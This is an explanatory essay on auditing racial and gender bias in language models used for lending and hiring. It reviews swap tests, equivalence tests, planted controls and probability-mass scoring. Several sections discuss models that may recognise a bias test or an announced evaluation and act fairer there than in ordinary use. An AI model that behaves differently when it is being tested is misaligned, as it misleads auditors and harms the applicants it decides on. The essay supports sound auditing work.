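Suppose the invented lender uses a language model, has corrected it for race, and has committed to the corrected version, so an auditor knows which model makes the live decisions. The auditor runs a swap test and finds no significant difference between groups. The model may no longer rely on race. But the test may also have included too few applications to detect a small effect, or differed from real use in a way that matters, for instance by leaving out the lender's instructions. Or the model may respond to signs of a bias test and treat ordinary applications differently. The result looks the same in all four cases, so the auditor needs other evidence to tell them apart.

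### Removal or overcorrection

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran a swap test of hiring decisions on fourteen models. For each of about 6,000 real US job postings, they built four pairs of candidate profiles, for a total of 24,024 pairs. The two profiles in a pair were identical except that one had a name typical of Black Americans and the other a name typical of white Americans. Each model answered "yes" or "no" to whether each candidate should get a phone interview.

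GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, selected candidates with white names 2.12 percentage points more often than candidates with Black names. It chose only the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant gap.

A smaller test could easily have missed the 2023 bias. In 500 pairs, the same rates would give about 20 flips one way and 9 the other. The McNemar statistic would then be 3.4, below the 3.84 needed for significance.

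Among OpenAI's models, the gap went from 2.12 points in favour of white names in GPT-3.5-turbo to 0.61 points in favour of Black names in GPT-4o-mini (2024), then shrank to an insignificant 0.14 points in GPT-5.4-mini (2026). Gao and colleagues, who consider a gap in either direction unfair, suggest that later training first pushed the models past neutrality and then brought them back. The results fit this explanation, but the three models are different products, and only one model represents 2023.

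Where the gap reversed, training clearly didn't remove the reliance on race. Llama 3.1 8B, which had the 3.01-point gap, gave the two candidates different answers in 15% of pairs, compared with 6% for GPT-3.5-turbo. For the models with no gap, it is harder to tell whether training removed race as a factor or added an opposite bias that happens to cancel the old one. Ganguli and colleagues had seen a model's gap pass through zero during training as its bias changed direction.

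Swapping names within a racial group would help distinguish these explanations. Changing a name may sometimes flip the decision even when both names suggest the same race. If race no longer matters, swapping a Black name for a white one should flip the decision no more often than swapping one white name for another. If two opposing influences cancel on average, swaps between Black and white names will probably flip it more often.

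A clean result for one attribute also doesn't show that a system is unbiased on another. Claude 3 Haiku showed no significant racial gap, but it favoured women by 5.80 points, the widest gender gap in the study.

A clean result on one kind of output also doesn't carry over to another. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, November 2026) reported salary estimates for 2,484 résumés, each in twelve versions that varied the candidate's apparent gender and ethnicity. Five models, including the older GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, each played two kinds of recruiter. In all ten combinations, the average estimate was higher for men, by 0.98% to 2.82%. By contrast, most of the later models in the interview test had favoured women.

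Names and pronouns account for only part of the salary gap, because the men's versions also used words such as "decisive" and the women's used words such as "empathetic". Keita and colleagues therefore gave both versions the same descriptions in 300 résumés. A man's name, title and pronouns still raised the salary estimate in three of four models for one kind of recruiter, but in only one of four for the other. Where this effect was detectable, it accounted for between a third and three fifths of the original gap.

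### Transparent and disguised comparisons

Audits sometimes disagree even about the same model. In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) cites an earlier study in which GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B preferred women when choosing between job candidates but assigned women lower salaries. To find out how much test format matters, Lukk wrote 600 requests for financial aid and gave them to 14 models in several formats.

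When the models rated one request at a time from 1 to 5, requests with Black names scored 0.09 points higher than those with white names, and requests with Hispanic and Asian names also had a small advantage. When the models ranked several requests, those with Asian names placed 0.067 positions lower than those with white names, and Black names showed no effect. The format changed the direction of the bias for Asian names, although every effect was small.

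In a third task, the models divided $10,000 among several people. In a transparent comparison, the requests were identical except for the names. In a disguised comparison, the people's situations also differed, so no single prompt looked like an audit. Lukk could still estimate the effect of race because each group appeared equally often with each situation across the disguised prompts.

| | Transparent | Disguised |
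|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for everyone, race comparisons (median model) | 100% | 2% |
| Average gap by race | $36 | $121 |
| Equal shares for everyone, gender comparisons (median model) | 100% | 28% |
| Average gap by gender | $25 | $102 |

An auditor who used only transparent comparisons would have found little bias in most of these models. But some of the increase in the disguised comparisons may be noise. Lukk averaged the absolute size of each model's gap, and chance would put that average above zero even if no model were biased. If an unbiased model's estimated gap had a standard error of $100, its absolute gap would average about $80. The amounts vary far more when the situations differ, so chance inflates the disguised figures more.

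Lukk offers three possible reasons for the equal shares. The models may recognise a test, they may respond to the prompt's resemblance to bias tests in their training data, or they may be right to treat identical requests equally. Lukk argues that the behaviour is specific to race and gender, because models almost never gave equal shares when the requests differed only in the cause of the person's need. But many people would consider a cause such as drinking or a layoff when dividing the money, so unequal shares are unsurprising there. A better comparison would vary an irrelevant detail that is unrelated to any protected attribute.

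### Planted controls and equivalence bounds

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) made that comparison and also tested whether Lukk's reversal between ratings and rankings occurs in hiring, lending and emergency medicine. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated applications, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked four applications at a time, with ties allowed.

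Comparing Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with white ones, and women with men, in three fields and three formats gives 36 contrasts. To limit false alarms across so many tests, Vohra and Ravikiran used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which sorts the p-values and looks for the largest $k$ such that

$$p_{(k)}\le\frac{0.05\,k}{36}$$

where $p_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th smallest. The $k$ smallest then count as significant. None of the 36 contrasts did, and the reversal didn't appear.

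Not every estimate was close to zero. In lending, Black names raised the rating by 0.045 points on the 5-point scale, with a 95% interval from 0.016 to 0.074. That implies a p-value of roughly 0.003, which would be significant in a single test but is above 0.0014, the threshold for the smallest of 36 p-values. Correcting for multiple tests reduces the risk of false alarms but makes small effects easier to miss.

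To find out how small an effect they could detect, Vohra and Ravikiran added disparities of known size, called planted controls, to the medical rankings and checked whether their analysis recovered them.

| Planted disparity (rank positions) | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

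The analysis reliably detected disparities of 0.25 or more, but Lukk had reported one of only 0.067. These controls also test only the statistics, not whether a biased model would show bias in response to these prompts. To test that, an auditor has to plant the bias in the model, as Arcuschin and colleagues did when they instructed a model to favour certain applicants.

An equivalence test provides better evidence that an effect is small. An ordinary test checks whether the data rule out a gap of zero, while an equivalence test checks whether they rule out a gap as large as a margin chosen in advance. At the usual 5% level, the largest gap still compatible with the data is about

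$$|\text{estimate}|+1.645\times\text{standard error}$$

and the test succeeds if this bound is smaller than the margin. For rankings in hiring, the estimate was 0.008 positions with a standard error of 0.027, so the bound is 0.052. This is below the margin of 0.067, the size of Lukk's effect. Vohra and Ravikiran reached this precision only by collecting more data after seeing their first estimate, which they disclose. The original sample gave a bound of 0.174.

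For ratings in hiring, the bound was 0.084 points, just inside the margin of 0.090, but the ordinary 95% interval, from 0.002 to 0.092, excluded zero. This suggests that these models gave Black names a slight advantage, probably smaller than the one Lukk found. The study could reliably detect only effects of at least 0.132 positions in the lending rankings and 0.232 in the medical rankings, so a penalty of Lukk's size remains possible in both.

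Vohra and Ravikiran took their margins from Lukk's results because they wanted to test those results. A lender should choose its margin by the harm a gap would do. If it decides 50,000 applications a year from group B, a 1-point gap could mean 500 wrongful refusals. Let $m$ be the margin and $d$ the share of pairs in which a swap changes the decision. If the true gap is zero, the number of pairs needed for an 80% chance of passing the equivalence test is about

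$$n=\frac{(1.645+1.28)^2\,d}{m^2}$$

With $d$ at 6% and a margin of 1 point, this is about 5,100 pairs. A margin of half a point takes about 20,500.

The same method makes the result for GPT-5.4-mini more informative. Even if its decisions flipped as often as Llama 3.1 8B's, the hiring data would rule out a racial gap larger than about 0.6 points in that test.

These bounds apply only to short prompts that ask for a bare number or a one-word answer. Karvonen and Marks found gaps of several points when they added details about the employer, so a lender can't assume that a bound from a simplified prompt will hold for its own prompt. Vohra and Ravikiran reran Lukk's charity requests on their five models. Both estimates had the same direction as Lukk's, but their intervals included zero, so it is unclear whether the reversal depends on the charity setting, the older models, or Lukk's ranking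 format, which didn't allow ties.

### Why ties do not prove concealment

In Vohra and Ravikiran's transparent comparisons, the models ranked all four candidates equally every time. They also gave ties every time when otherwise identical candidates differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. If the models had recognised a test and were concealing a racial preference, one would expect ties when only race differed but not when only a hobby did. The instructions allowed ties, and a tie is the right answer for identical applications.

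The ties may depend on identical wording. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) reworded one of two equally qualified résumés and allowed the models to choose neither. The models often chose one anyway.

Test recognition, a model's ability to tell that an input is part of a bias test, is also hard to measure. Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model one of its earlier requests in a new session and asked what the request was for. The answers depended on how they asked.

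| What the model had received | Chose "fairness test" from a list | Described a fairness or bias test unprompted |
|---|---|---|
| Identical applications, names suggest different races | 100% | 89% |
| Identical applications, different hobby or neighbourhood | 100% | 89% |
| Different applications, names suggest different races | 70% | 2% |
| Different applications, names suggest the same race | 74% | 5% |

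The last row contains no racial comparison, so the 74% must come largely from the list, which suggests the answer to the model. The unprompted answers indicate that disguising the test works, though they may miss cases where a model recognises the test but doesn't mention it. They also can't show whether recognition affected the original decisions, because the models gave them afterwards. Every set of identical applications was also easy to recognise as a test, so this experiment can't determine whether the ties occurred because the applications were identical or because the models recognised the test.

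Disguised tests are harder to build correctly. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their instructions, their schedule gave Black names weaker applications, which averaged 2.96 points under the original wording, compared with 3.39 for those with white names. As a result, Black names seemed to lose 0.32 rating points under one version, but the difference fell to 0.01 when the same applications were compared. Giving Black names stronger applications could likewise hide a real penalty. The application listed first also gained 0.11 of a position, at least as much as the estimated effect of any group.

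### Scoring by probability mass

A model can also make unbiased decisions while its probabilities lean towards one group. This is easiest to see in typed decision models, a new class of systems that choose from a fixed set of options and return a probability for each, rather than writing text. One of them, Jev, appeared in September 2026, and companies already use it to score job candidates.

Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, tested Jev and eleven other models on BBQ, the benchmark of questions about stereotypes. In its ambiguous questions, the right answer is to abstain. The standard bias score for these questions amounts to

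$$100\times(a-o)$$

where $a$ is the share of answers that follow the stereotype and $o$ is the share that go against it. Jev abstained on 99.5% of the ambiguous questions. Across all of them, its score therefore had to be between −0.5 and 0.5, however stereotyped the remaining answers were. (In single categories, where it abstained less often, the score reached 4.8.)

Probability-mass scoring replaces these shares with average probabilities. For example, one question asked whether a judge or a line cook speaks proper English. Jev assigned a probability of 0.64 to abstaining, 0.36 to the judge and 0.00 to the cook. Counting only its top answer, which was to abstain, gives a score of 0, while probability-mass scoring gives 100 × (0.36 − 0.00) = 36.

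Jev's mass score was higher than its ordinary score in all eleven categories. The difference averaged only 1.3 points and was largest for age, where the ordinary score was 2.9 and the mass score was 7.6. The size of the difference is uncertain because Jev returns probabilities to only two decimal places, so many small ones become zero. For the five other models built for this kind of output, the mass score was no higher than the ordinary score.

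A bias that appears only in a model's probabilities can affect its decisions once an operator changes the settings. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite another audit, in which removing the option to abstain led to stereotyped answers with a confidence of 0.79. Likewise, a loan model that passes a swap test at one cut-off may fail it at another.

An average can also look neutral because the model gives the same answer regardless of the input. In another benchmark, the models read two sentences and judged whether the first was more stereotypical, with each pair shown in both orders. Qwen3.5-9B identified the stereotypical sentence with a probability of 1.000 when it came first and 0.005 when it came second. The average is almost exactly 0.5, the score of an unbiased model, but only because the model answered yes nearly every time. Similarly, a loan model that approves everyone would pass every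 swap test.

Castleman and colleagues propose to remedy this by also testing whether a screener can recognise the better candidate. They generated résumés for 186 real job descriptions, then added qualifications the employer preferred or removed ones it required, so that one candidate in each pair was clearly better. A valid screener has to prefer that candidate as well as ignore race and sex. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better candidate 96% of the time. In some occupations, such as software engineering, some models favoured Black candidates and women among equally qualified people. Castleman and colleagues take this as a sign of "over-alignment".

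### What happens when a prompt announces a test

The best experimental evidence that announcing a test can change a model's bias doesn't involve protected attributes. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The prompt also mentioned a bet. An estimate on one side of a threshold would send money to a good cause, and one on the other side would send it to a bad cause. With $p$ as the share of estimates on the side that helps the good cause, they measured bias as

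$$2(p-0.5)$$

Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored about 0.8, which means that about 90% of their estimates fell on that side.

Betley and colleagues then added a note to some models' prompts saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation. This reduced the bias in almost all of them, nearly to zero in Claude Opus 4.7 and to a negative value in Gemini 3.1 Pro. They take this as evidence that the original bias didn't arise because the models secretly recognised a test, since in that case the note should have changed nothing. An auditor may therefore see a bias shrink or disappear when the prompt announces a test, even though it is still present in ordinary use.

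It isn't clear that the models' answers changed because they treated the situation as a test. The note may have worked as a general request to be careful, although asking Claude Opus 4.7 not to give a biased answer had little effect. But two long system prompts that weren't about being tested cut that model's bias by more than half, so other added text can have a similar effect.

Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, argue that such shifts don't require awareness of being tested. They asked six open models to complete sentences about people with certain physical traits, such as a moustache. When the prompt mentioned gender or was written as an instruction, the models shifted from "he" towards "they". Gao and Kreiss point out that training data include bias tests, which are worded differently from other text. A model that has learned how such tests are usually answered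 will give more neutral answers when a prompt has similar wording. The argument applies only to wording that resembles known tests. It could also explain the effect of the evaluation note, because text that announces an evaluation probably precedes careful answers in the training data too.

A clean result from a recognisable test may not hold in real use. If familiar wording makes the model behave differently in tests, changing the wording should remove the difference. If the model is responding to other signs of a test, such as invented companies or unusually tidy applications, new wording won't be enough.

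### Which tests would support a claim of removal

No single test excludes all the other explanations, but the lender can combine several, each aimed at a different one.

| Test | What a good result rules out |
|---|---|
| Equivalence test, with a margin based on harm | A gap above the margin that the sample was too small to detect |
| Same test on a copy of the model with a planted bias | A test that can't detect a bias of that size |
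| Swaps between two names from the same group | Large opposing effects of race that cancel on average |
| Pairs in which one applicant is clearly better | A model that gives nearly everyone the same answer |
| Comparison of probabilities as well as decisions | A lean that a new cut-off would expose |
| The lender's real prompts and every output it uses | A bias missing only from a simplified test |
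| Disguised swaps that no prompt announces | A clean result that depends on obvious signs of a test |

The planted bias should be about as large as the margin, since detecting a much larger one proves little.

Telling the model in half of the prompts that it is being tested can reveal bias but can't rule it out. If a racial gap in its decisions appears only when the model isn't told, the lender has found a bias that an announced audit would miss. If neither half shows a gap, the model may not rely on race, or it may have recognised the test without being told.

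To make the model less likely to recognize a test, the lender can copy real applications as they arrive, change only the signal of group membership, and send each copy through the ordinary system at a random time. Each prompt then contains one realistic application with nothing to compare it to. In Vohra and Ravikiran's unprompted check, the models never described an application shown alone as a bias test. The lender must keep the copies out of its records and make sure none leads to an actual loan. It should also repeat the tests after every update and keep drawing new applications, because a flexible model can behave one way on a finite audit set and differently on other cases. A probe that still detects race in the activations wouldn't by itself refute a claim that the bias has been removed.
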